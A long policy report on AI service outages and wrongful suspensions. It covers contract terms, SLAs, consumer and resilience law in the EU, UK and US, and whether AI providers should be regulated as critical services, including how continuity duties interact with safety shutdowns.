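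The clinic could turn off its note-writing software for one afternoon every three months and see how late the appointments run. It could also put a few deliberate mistakes into drafts for invented patients and count how many the doctors catch. The practice sessions will take some time, but they also keep the doctors used to writing notes by hand.

Many plans rely on people taking over when the AI fails. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that a documented fallback without resources offers no protection. A manual process counts as a fallback only if it has staff who still know how to do the work and practise it often enough. Shelby gives the example of a company whose AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a staffed call centre as backup. The company might later shrink the call centre because the assistant works so well. If the assistant handles 800 of every 1,000 calls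 and the company keeps only enough people for the other 200, those people will face five times their normal work when the assistant fails.

The same test applies to the clinic's plan for a nurse to skim its 150 overnight messages when the sorting software fails. At ten seconds each, that takes 25 minutes. The plan works if a nurse is free for that long when the clinic opens, but if every nurse is already with patients, the message about chest pain will wait.

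## What contracts and laws require today

The clinic has to plan for mornings when its software is unavailable because nobody has promised that the software will work. The AI provider's contract is with the vendor, and most laws on outages protect banks, power networks and other organisations much larger than a clinic.

### What consumers agree to

People who use ChatGPT or Claude outside Europe get no promise of availability. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) offer ChatGPT "as is" and do not guarantee uninterrupted service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) offer Claude "as available" and let the company suspend or discontinue it at any time without notice. ConductAtlas found these Anthropic terms still in place in October 2026. The table compares both sets of terms with the May 2024 version of Google's general terms for US users.

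| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | No promise | No promise | Reasonable skill and care, but no promise of availability |
| Closing a service | Advance notice | Notice where feasible | Reasonable notice, except in urgent cases |
| Most it will pay | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is more |
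| Refunds | Unused prepaid services if OpenAI discontinues them | Rest of the subscription if Anthropic ends it without a breach by the user | Under separate subscription terms |

Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google, or $120 from Anthropic. Few people would get that much after an outage, because OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude liability for most of the losses it causes, such as lost profits.

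OpenAI also requires most of these users to settle disputes individually, through private arbitration or small claims court, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening the account. If an outage costs a million people $5 each, the total loss is $5 million, but hardly anyone will start a case over $5. Anthropic sends disputes to courts in San Francisco instead.

Users in Europe get better terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, commit the company to reasonable skill and care and require it to act "reasonably and objectively" when it suspends someone. OpenAI normally tries to warn people before closing an account so that they can export their data, and the terms set no fixed cap on what it will pay a private user. The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) keeps a cap of six months' fees or €100, but lets users leave after a major change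 and get a refund for the unused part of their subscription.

OpenAI also promises European users at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them. It gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o in February 2026. If the same promise applied then, a European who relied on GPT-4o could argue that OpenAI broke the promise. OpenAI could answer that it never promised to provide any particular model, and that most people lost nothing when a newer model replaced GPT-4o.

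These protections are weaker for people who use a personal account for work. OpenAI applies a separate addendum to business use, which rules out claims for lost profits and restores the cap of 12 months' fees or $100. Anthropic's European consumer terms do not allow commercial use, so a freelance developer in Europe who writes clients' code on a personal Claude plan seems to be breaking them and should sign up under the commercial terms.

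### What business customers can buy

Providers usually promise uptime to business customers in a service level agreement (SLA), which sets a target and the compensation for missing it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets a monthly uptime target of 99.5% for most models and 95% for some that Google offers only for a short time. A customer gets a credit of 10% of the monthly bill if uptime falls below 99.5%, 25% if it falls below 99% and 50% if it falls below 95%.

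Google Cloud counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests fail with a server error for at least five consecutive minutes. If the API failed completely for four minutes at a time, 120 times in a month, the customer would lose eight hours of service and Google would count no downtime. Only errors with codes in the 500s count, so a failure like OpenAI's Codex outage in June 2026, which produced the code 429, would be excluded. Wrong answers and suspensions for suspected abuse would also be excluded.

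Customers must claim a credit within 30 days and supply log files showing when the failures occurred. The credit applies only to future bills, and customers get no other compensation for a missed target.

OpenAI sells a higher uptime target at a higher price. *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% uptime for every model in the service, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but promises a minimum speed only for older models. Customers pay for this service by use. Large companies can instead buy fixed capacity with the same uptime target under *Scale Tier for API Customers*. One unit for GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day with a 30-day minimum, or at least $22,500. For newer models, *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers reserved capacity that stays available during peak demand.

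OpenAI's compensation for missed targets is less clear. Its *Fast mode FAQ* mentions possible credits for slow service under "eligible Enterprise agreements", so a freelance developer who pays extra for Fast mode may not be compensated. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) also use "credit" for usage that a customer has paid for in advance, so the word doesn't always mean compensation.

Uptime commitments for the same AI model can differ by seller. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* reports that Microsoft includes a 99.9% uptime target when it sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, while many companies buy directly from AI providers on standard terms with no uptime guarantee. Redress Compliance is a consultancy that advises on such contracts, so it has an interest in finding gaps in them.

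The customer bears most of the risk even under a business agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement limited each side's total liability to 12 months' fees and excluded lost profits, except in cases such as gross negligence. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that a new version took effect on 1 January 2026. The copy it made in August still excludes indirect losses and makes most fees non-refundable.

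Business customers had stronger protections in a suspension. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to make reasonable efforts to warn a customer first. In a security emergency, it had to try to keep the restriction narrow and to restore access promptly once the customer had fixed the problem. The "reasonable efforts" standard still allows an immediate suspension, but a company with a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had not met it.

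### What a credit pays and what an outage costs

Suppose the clinic's vendor uses Gemini through Google's cloud and the model is down for eight hours on a working day. In a 30-day month,

availability = 1 − 8 ÷ 720 = 98.9%,

so the vendor gets a credit of 25%. The clinic's doctors write 120 notes a day, or 2,640 in a month with 22 working days. If the model costs five cents a note, the clinic's share of the vendor's bill is $132 and its share of the credit is $33.

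The same outage adds about ten hours of typing for the six doctors. At $100 an hour, that costs $1,000, so the credit covers about 3% of the loss. Google pays the credit to the vendor, which has to pass it on only if its contract with the clinic requires that. Across 500 similar clinics, the vendor would receive $16,500 for an outage that cost the clinics $500,000.

Even refunding the whole month's bill would cover only 13% of the clinic's loss, because the model costs far less than the work it saves is worth. Credits give a provider some reason to avoid outages, but they are a poor substitute for insurance. Larger credits would help the clinic less than contract terms that let it leave after repeated failures and require the vendor to warn it before changing the model.

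### What consumer law adds

EU law gives consumers rights that a contract can't remove. The Digital Content Directive, which national laws have applied since January 2022, requires a digital service to have the qualities people can reasonably expect, including continuity. Its preamble treats short interruptions as a fault if they are "more than negligible" or keep happening. The directive also covers many free services that use people's data for more than delivering the service, so it probably covers a free chatbot that trains on conversations.

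If the provider can't fix the fault, the consumer can ask for a lower price or, for a more serious fault, end the contract. The reduction for an outage is small. Eight hours of a €20 monthly subscription are worth about 22 cents, while a month lost to a wrongful ban is worth the full €20. Consumer organisations can bring joint claims in the EU, and a million subscribers each owed 22 cents would be owed about €220,000 in total.

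The directive also limits changes to a service. The contract must give a valid reason for them, and if a change makes the service noticeably worse, the provider must normally announce it in advance and let the consumer cancel without charge. This would help someone attached to an old model get their money back, but it would not restore the model. A separate EU law on unfair terms lets courts strike out clauses that heavily disadvantage consumers, such as one that lets the provider end the contract without notice when it has no serious reason to.

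In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill and to supply paid digital content of satisfactory quality. It also requires a facility that receives digital content from a consumer and sends content back to remain available for a reasonable time. That description fits chatbots well, but Parliament had products such as online games in mind, and it is unclear how a court would apply the section to a chatbot. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

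US law leaves more to the contract. Companies can usually disclaim warranties, but a disclaimer deep in the terms does not excuse a false advertisement. If a provider advertised constant availability while knowing that its service often failed, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could treat that as deceptive. An honest provider that has frequent outages but makes no promises about availability is probably not breaking laws against deception.

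### Negligence and product liability

No court appears to have decided whether an AI provider must compensate someone for an outage or a mistaken ban. Legion LegalTech sued the US government, not Anthropic, over Claude Fable 5.

A negligence claim for lost income would be difficult because American and British courts generally don't allow people to recover purely financial losses through negligence, and leave those losses to the contract. This rule would usually apply to the freelance developer whose agents stopped overnight.

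The dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike shows a possible exception. Delta claimed losses of more than $500 million after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta's gross negligence claim go ahead without deciding who was at fault. Delta also had an advantage that most chatbot users would lack, because the update had crashed Delta's computers. An ordinary AI outage makes the provider's service unavailable but leaves the customer's equipment working.

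Courts are more willing to find a duty to avoid harm when the harm is physical injury. In the United States, someone who undertakes to protect another person can be liable if they carelessly stop and that person is hurt because they relied on the protection. This argument is stronger against a company that sells a crisis service than against one that sells a general chatbot. The injured person would also have to show that the service would probably have prevented the harm, which is hard when another chatbot or a crisis line was available.

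Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of Character.AI to proceed in a case over the death of a teenager who had used the app. The parties later settled. Those claims concerned harm from a working chatbot, whereas a claim over lost access would have to treat the loss of access as the defect.

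That argument will be somewhat easier in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, even when people use it over the internet. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data, and a contract can't exclude this liability. It also covers digital services that a product needs to function. If a medical alarm depends on an AI service and fails to go off during an outage, an injured patient would have a plausible claim.

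The person who talks to a chatbot at night would have a weaker claim. A product is defective under the directive when it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and few people can expect a general chatbot to be available in every crisis. The directive doesn't cover lost profits, so it doesn't help the developer.

### Laws on operational resilience

Operational resilience is the ability to keep an important service running through a disruption, or to restore it in time. Shelby separates laws on operational resilience from laws on whether AI can be trusted. An accurate, fair and well-documented AI system can still leave a bank unable to serve its customers when the system's provider has an outage. The table lists four resilience laws and the deadline each sets for a first report.

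| Law | Who must report | First report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms | Four hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Set by each country; for designated suppliers, 1% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | As soon as practicable | Public censure, or limits on serving financial firms |
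| EU NIS2 directive | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors | 24 hours | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, for the most important organisations |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, IT service companies and designated suppliers | 24 hours | £17 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology suppliers, test their systems and assess concentration risk, the danger that many organisations fail together because they depend on the same few suppliers. When a supplier supports an important function, the contract must include service levels, help during incidents and a plan for leaving. A bank therefore can't accept the "as is" terms that consumers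 accept when it buys services for such a function.

If a bank's AI system for approving payments fails for three hours and 150,000 customers can't pay, the bank must report the outage to its regulator, even if the AI provider caused it. The outage would count as a major incident because it disrupts a critical service, lasts more than two hours and affects more than 100,000 customers. An outage of the bank's internal writing assistant would not count as major.

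European regulators can also directly supervise suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. A bank is therefore buying from a supervised company if it uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, but not if it buys Claude directly from Anthropic.

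British financial firms must set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption they will accept, and stay within it even in severe scenarios. Shelby reports that about three quarters of these firms already used AI by late 2024, but argues that many don't connect it to these rules because one team checks AI for fairness and accuracy while another plans for outages. Tolerances measured in hours of downtime also wouldn't detect a decline in quality like Claude Code's in 2026, because the product kept responding throughout.

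The critical third parties regime adds duties for the suppliers themselves, including regular tests and a yearly self-assessment, but it binds only those that the Treasury designates. In July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers.

Of the laws in the table, NIS2 is the most likely to require an AI provider to report an ordinary outage. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and its sectors include cloud computing and online search. A cloud service must report an incident if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over one million of them, whichever is fewer.

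ChatGPT's search features have 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, so a partial failure would reach a million people if it affected about one in 190 of them. ChatGPT already counts as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, and NIS2 uses almost the same definition, so a long, widespread outage would probably be reportable. Claude's status is less certain. Its API resembles a cloud service, since customers draw on shared computing power as they need it, but no regulator appears to have decided whether it is one.

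A mistaken mass suspension could also qualify, because a software fault that locks people out makes the service unavailable to them. To reach the thresholds, OpenAI's error of 5 June 2026 would have had to affect about a million Europeans or cause serious financial loss. An error that large would probably have attracted far more attention than this one did. A single wrongful ban would fall far below the thresholds.

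NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through each country's own law. OpenAI and Anthropic both contract with European consumers through Irish companies, and Ireland missed the October 2024 deadline for passing its version. Irish legislation therefore largely determines what either company has to report and what fines it risks.

UK regulations from 2018 require larger cloud services and search engines to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to widen those rules, and Shelby still calls it a bill in July 2026. It would require companies to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The bill doesn't name any AI developer, but regulators could designate one as a critical supplier if its failure would seriously disrupt an essential service.

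The GDPR can also require a company to report an outage. European regulators treat even a temporary loss of access to personal data as a possible breach, which the company must report within 72 hours if it puts people at risk. A hospital that can't open patients' records would have to report it, and so might a clinic whose vendor loses a day of recorded consultations. Losing access to old recipes for a few hours would not require a report.

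### Laws written for AI

The EU's AI Act has few provisions on continuity of service. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medical devices or hiring, to withstand errors and faults, and suggests backup plans as one way to do this. But the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, deferred the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. General chatbots and software that only drafts a doctor's notes aren't normally considered high-risk.

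The EU AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. These include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An ordinary outage is reversible, so it would qualify only if it led to one of the other harms. The Act covers indirect causes, so if a hospital's triage system stopped because its model was down and a patient died, the provider might have to report it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

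California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers events even further removed from everyday outages. Large AI developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury, or a developer losing control of a model. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar purpose and a 72-hour reporting deadline. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

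An eight-hour outage or 100,000 mistaken suspensions would not count as an incident under either state's law. A developer could even avoid an incident by switching off a dangerous model, which would serve the laws' purpose. Because these laws treat the model as the source of danger, they offer little to people harmed by losing access to it.

Laws on companion chatbots come closer to meeting the needs of someone who talks to one at night. California's SB 243 and a New York law both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. Harmed users in California can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and New York can seek up to $15,000 a day. But neither law requires a company to keep the chatbot running, give notice before closing it, or show crisis contacts when the login fails.

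SB 243 forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot unless they maintain a suicide-prevention procedure. If the software that detects suicidal messages fails while the model still works, a lawyer might therefore advise taking the whole service offline. That would probably be too cautious, because a brief fault doesn't necessarily mean that the company has stopped maintaining the procedure.

### What the three users are owed

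None of these laws entitles the three users to uninterrupted service. The table lists what they can claim, assuming the developer has a business account and the person who talks to a chatbot at night pays for a personal one. In the EU, the developer may also benefit from the Data Act, which requires cloud providers to help customers switch. Anthropic already describes a switching process in its European consumer terms, but it starts with two months' notice, so it helps with a planned move but not an outage. The clinic's strongest legal protection concerns its patients' data. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires both the clinic and its vendor to plan for emergencies that make electronic records unavailable. The GDPR and its British equivalent require them to be able to restore access promptly.

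| User | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance developer | What the contract promises; possibly help with switching; reasons for some suspensions | What the contract promises | What the contract promises |
| Person who talks to a chatbot at night | Reasonable continuity; a lower price after significant interruptions; notice of harmful changes | Reasonable care and skill; fair contract terms | Honest advertising; a procedure for suicidal users in California and New York, if the law covers the chatbot |
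| Clinic with six doctors | What the vendor promises; prompt restoration of patients' data | What the vendor promises; prompt restoration of patients' data | What the vendor promises; an emergency plan for patients' electronic records |

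## Whether AI providers should be regulated as critical services

Whether an AI provider should have duties like those of a phone company or a power supplier depends on the provider, the use and the duty. Anthropic sells the same model to people who want recipes, to programmers and, through cloud companies, to banks. A duty to explain its outages would be easy to meet, but a duty to serve everyone without interruption would require keeping GPUs idle most of the year and could discourage the company from switching off a dangerous model.

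### Four tests of criticality

Laws on critical services use similar tests. The EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities, such as power and water companies, requires governments to consider how many people use a service, how badly and for how long a disruption would affect them, and what alternatives they have. Under DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance, the criteria for designating a technology supplier as critical include its systemic importance, its part in essential financial activities and the availability of suitable alternatives, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

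Together these laws suggest four tests: how many people depend on a service, how much they would lose, how quickly the harm would begin, and how easily they could find a substitute.

| Test | General chatbot | Companion app | Model inside a bank or hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number dependent | Very many users, but a small share of them | Far fewer users, but a larger share of them | Customers or patients, who may not know the model exists |
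| Severity of loss | Usually small | Often distress; possible danger in a crisis | Missed payments or late treatment |
| Speed of harm | Usually slow | Minutes in a crisis, otherwise days | Minutes to hours |
| Substitute | Another chatbot within a minute | Another chatbot, but not the same companion | Whatever the institution has kept ready |

The number of users is a poor measure by itself. A better one is

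people with a serious loss = users × share who need the service for something important × share of those without a substitute.

A regulator who looked only at the number of users could miss a small AI service whose interruption would seriously affect many people. Suppose ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, 1% of them need it for something important that week, and 10% of those have no substitute. An interruption lasting all week would then seriously affect 1.2 million people. Suppose also that a companion app has two million users, 20% of them depend on it, and 60% of those have no substitute. The same interruption there would seriously affect 240,000 people, a fifth as many as at ChatGPT, although the app has one six-hundredth of the users. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

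The same model can also meet the tests for a critical service in one use but not in another. A bank can manage without its writing assistant for a week, but may have to stop payments within minutes if it loses the model that checks them for fraud. It therefore makes more sense to designate a particular service than a whole company. Britain does this. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury has limited its oversight to specific systemic services and expects to designate only a small number of suppliers.

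### The argument from concentration risk

Financial regulators worry most about many firms failing together. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, was already concerned about over-reliance on a few AI providers, according to Payment Expert's *Bank of England deep dives into AI’s financial stability risks* (2025). Shelby notes that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reached similar conclusions.

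The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI makes it easier for attackers to find weaknesses in software, so banks have to repair their systems faster and may come to rely on a handful of AI providers to do it. An outage at one of those providers could slow down repairs at many banks at once. The Bank treats this reliance as a possible new channel of concentration risk even in its most favourable scenario, in which defenders stay ahead of attackers. It also cites an International Monetary Fund analysis that emphasises the danger of shared suppliers.

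Suppose ten banks use one provider's model and all keep the same second provider as a backup. Each bank tests switching to the backup on its own, and it works. When the first provider fails, all ten switch within the same few minutes, and the backup may not have enough capacity for them all. Only someone who knows every bank's plans can see this problem in advance, so a bank can't detect it by examining only its own.

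Nikhil Rathi, who runs Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), made a similar case for supervising cloud companies. When thousands of firms share a provider, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", he said in a statement quoted in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026) reports a Treasury finding that two-thirds of British firms rely on the same four cloud companies. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms. This is good evidence about cloud companies, but the evidence about AI models is weaker because no outage at a model developer seems to have stopped a large part of the financial system yet.

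In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained that Britain's powers over critical suppliers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Her committee wanted the Treasury to commit to bringing major AI and cloud companies under these powers before the end of the year. In July the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It added five more suppliers in November, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, but none of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

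The EU may be the first to designate an AI provider as critical. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps direct oversight under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, according to Business Quarter. A designated company would have to answer requests for information and accept inspections, and its supervisor would send it recommendations.

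American authorities disagree about regulating AI in finance. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year placing AI agents outside their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. The federal agencies do support closer oversight of some suppliers. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they proposed it for the companies that run banks' core systems, partly because those companies sometimes tell banks too little.

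### Shelby's framework

Shelby makes the most detailed case for applying resilience rules to AI, based on the difference between trustworthiness and resilience. A firm can satisfy the rules on trustworthy AI, such as most of the EU's AI Act, and still have no way to keep its service running when a system fails.

Shelby gives the example of a bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model. The model may pass every check for accuracy and bias. But if the bank has also scrapped the old rules, it has no fallback when the model fails, and must either hold up payments or let them through unchecked. A review of the model would not find this problem, because nothing is wrong with the model.

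To find such cases, Shelby sorts each use of AI into four tiers by its criticality (how important it is to a service) and substitutability (how easily the firm could carry on without it). A use is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over, "degradable" if the firm could fall back on a reduced or manual service, and "irreducible" if there is no workable alternative.

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
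|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Decide how much disruption is tolerable and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Make sure it doesn't gradually become important |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Monitor it normally |

Under Shelby's rule, a fallback without trained staff doesn't count, so an important system can move from tier 2 to tier 1 regardless of the firm's records. The clinic's note-writing software is in tier 2 as long as the doctors can still write notes themselves. Its message-sorting software looks similar on paper, but it is in tier 1 if no nurse is free in the morning to read 150 messages.

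Shelby wants firms to set a limit for wrong answers as well as downtime. A bank could test its model each day on 500 old payments with known right answers, and go back to its fixed rules if the model gets more than ten wrong. This would catch a large drop in accuracy even when the model is otherwise running normally. It would often miss a small drop, and the old payments will gradually become less like new ones.

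A provider can also be more important than any single use of its model. If a bank uses the same model for customer service, internal documents and checks on new customers, each use may seem minor, but an outage will stop all three at once. Shelby therefore recommends assessing the provider as a whole and writing software so that another provider's model can take over.

The framework is sensible, but Shelby illustrates it with invented examples and has not tested whether firms that use it recover faster. It has no numerical scale, so two careful people could place the same system in different tiers. A bank that uses a model through an API may not be told when the provider changes the model, which makes the limit for wrong answers harder to apply.

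All five of Shelby's steps are tasks for the institution that uses AI, so they support regulating banks and hospitals more than regulating OpenAI or Anthropic. The case for supervising the providers depends mainly on concentration, which Shelby acknowledges a single firm cannot fully assess.

### Objections to regulating providers

A law that kept a chatbot running would generally add very little for most people at home, because they can easily switch to a rival. Someone who wants help with a recipe can open another chatbot in a minute. Google used the same argument about search engines for years when competition authorities investigated it. The argument is much weaker for a person whose chatbot holds a year of conversations, and for a hospital that must test a new model and sign a contract before sending it patients' data. Having rivals available also doesn't help if everyone switches to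 the same one at once.

The cost of regulation falls most heavily on small companies. If inspections, tests and reports cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. With fewer start-ups, everyone would depend more on the largest companies. Regulators could avoid most of this cost by designating only the largest suppliers. But a bank may then prefer a supplier that regulators already inspect, so a start-up could lose business even though the law imposes no requirements on it.

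The FCA has argued that AI changes within months, so detailed rules suit it poorly. It has declined to write rules specifically for AI and relies on its general ones, as Shelby reports. The speed of change is a good reason not to write a particular model or testing method into law, but it is a weaker objection to resilience rules, which can stay the same when the technology changes. If a bank sets a two-hour limit for restoring customers' payments, that limit makes sense whether the bank uses a model from 2026 or 2030.

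Official status could also deepen reliance. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes research on the EU's wider AI framework. The researchers argue that regulators increasingly depend on large companies' infrastructure and expertise, which could give those companies more influence over how the rules work. Designation might have a similar effect, because a buyer at a bank could easily take "critical" to mean "approved". That may be one reason AI companies are interested in DORA. British rules forbid designated suppliers from presenting their status as an endorsement, and in both Britain and the EU the banks remain responsible for their own suppliers. These safeguards should help, but they can't stop a cautious buyer from choosing a supplier because it is familiar.

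A European regulator may have limited power over an American company. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the EU will gain over cloud providers, even though its list includes some of their European subsidiaries. A European supervisor can demand better plans and tests from a subsidiary, but it can't stop the US government from ordering the parent company to withdraw a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

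### Continuity and safety shutdowns

A duty to stay available could make AI more dangerous. If the law punishes every interruption, providers have a reason to delay the ones that safety requires. A provider should be able to switch off a model at once if it discovers that the model helps people build weapons or that an intruder has taken control of it. It should also be able to cut off a customer who is carrying out an attack.

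Current supervision creates little of this conflict. British suppliers designated as critical third parties must follow six general rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. The rules cover matters such as integrity, prudence and risk management, but none sets a minimum level of availability, so a company can follow them, run the required tests and still switch off a model.

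A stricter law, with fines for downtime, would need an exemption for safety shutdowns. Whether an exemption works depends on how far the provider trusts it. A company that considers only its own finances will pause a model when

p × L > R + q × F,

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is what the company would lose if it were real and the model kept running, R is the revenue lost during the pause, F is the fine, and q is the probability that the regulator rejects the company's reasons and imposes the fine.

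Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the company's loss from running the model in that case (L) is $300 million, and a pause costs $20 million in revenue. Without a fine, the company pauses, because keeping the model running has an expected loss of $30 million. With a $100 million fine for pausing and no exemption, a pause costs $120 million, so the company keeps the model running. If there is an exemption but the regulator refuses it one time in five, the expected cost of a pause falls to $40 million, which is still more than $30 million. The company pauses only if the chance of refusal is below 10%.

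An exemption therefore has to cover companies that make honest mistakes. The regulator should judge a decision to pause by the evidence the company had at the time, since most early warnings are uncertain and some will turn out to be false. Even with this protection, companies may pause too rarely, because L excludes most of the harm to other people.

A generous exemption for safety shutdowns is also easy to abuse. A provider short of GPUs could describe an ordinary outage as a safety measure, or retire an expensive model early by citing a vague risk. The law could require the provider to record its reasons when it acts, report them to the regulator within a day or two, limit the shutdown to the affected model or feature, and review it by a fixed date. It could also require the provider to keep old conversations and crisis contacts available where that is safe. None of these conditions would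 delay the shutdown.

Similar conditions could apply to bans. Regulation could let a provider block a suspected attacker immediately but require it to review the evidence before making the ban permanent.

Regulation should also protect functions instead of models. The law could require a bank to keep making payments without requiring it to use any particular model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, most of its customers could use an older model. Switching models fails if the danger affects all of a provider's models, for example because an intruder controls the servers they share. The provider may then have to switch everything off, and only fallbacks outside the company will work.

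Even a perfect exemption would not remove the practical pressure to keep a model running. If thousands of hospitals can't work without it, a government may ask the provider to leave it on despite a serious warning. The Bank of England already lists the precautionary shutdown of a shared service as one way disruption could spread to several firms, and UK Finance, which represents British banks, repeats the warning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a much more extreme version, in which people delegate so much to AI that they permanently lose meaningful influence over their future. The paper stresses that delegation alone doesn't lead to this, because people may still have other options and institutions that can reverse the arrangement.

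A hospital with fallbacks that let it manage for a day without its AI model is safer in an outage, and the provider has less reason to hesitate over shutting the model down. A law that made providers promise near-perfect availability could have the opposite effect, because hospitals might stop maintaining their fallbacks.

### Duties borrowed from telecoms, energy and banking

Phone companies offer a good model for reporting outages. In the United States, they must notify the Federal Communications Commission within two hours of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes:

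user-minutes = users affected × minutes.

A half-hour failure reaches that threshold if it affects 30,000 users, and a five-hour failure if it affects 3,000. The measure suits AI services because it also counts partial failures and mistaken suspensions. OpenAI took almost 17 hours to close its incident of 5 June 2026, in which it wrongly suspended some accounts. At that length, about 880 locked-out users would have been enough to reach the threshold, far fewer than the roughly one million needed under NIS2.

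But the American threshold is too low for the largest chatbots. A half-hour fault would count if it affected one in 40,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI would be filing reports constantly. A threshold 100 times higher would be more reasonable for outages, with a lower one for wrongful suspensions, since a locked-out user can't wait a few minutes and try again. The Commission keeps phone companies' reports confidential by default. AI providers could similarly give the regulator the technical details in confidence, but they should publish a short explanation of the cause, which their public reports now rarely contain.

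Rules on emergency calls are a more limited precedent. American mobile networks must carry an emergency call even from a phone without a subscription. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom expects phone companies to offer customers who depend on a digital landline a way to reach the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut. Both rules protect one essential function at modest cost. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to keep showing crisis contacts when the user has reached a usage limit, can't log in or has lost the account. The precedent doesn't extend to keeping the conversation itself going, because an emergency call reaches a trained person, while a chatbot may fail to recognise the emergency.

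Energy law protects people for whom disconnection would be dangerous. Australian suppliers generally may not cut off a home with registered life-support equipment. British suppliers keep a register of vulnerable customers, who get advance notice of planned power cuts and extra help in an emergency. Chatbot providers could offer a voluntary register so that people who rely on a particular model hear about its retirement earlier and get help moving their conversations. Users could join without giving a reason, so the provider would not have to collect medical information.

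The rule against disconnection is a poor fit for chatbots. Energy companies mostly disconnect people over unpaid bills, while AI providers mostly ban them for what they seem to have done with the service. A protected status would be valuable to someone misusing the service, and doctors have no agreed way to certify that someone needs a chatbot. It would be reasonable, though, to let someone whose payment fails keep reading old conversations for a few months.

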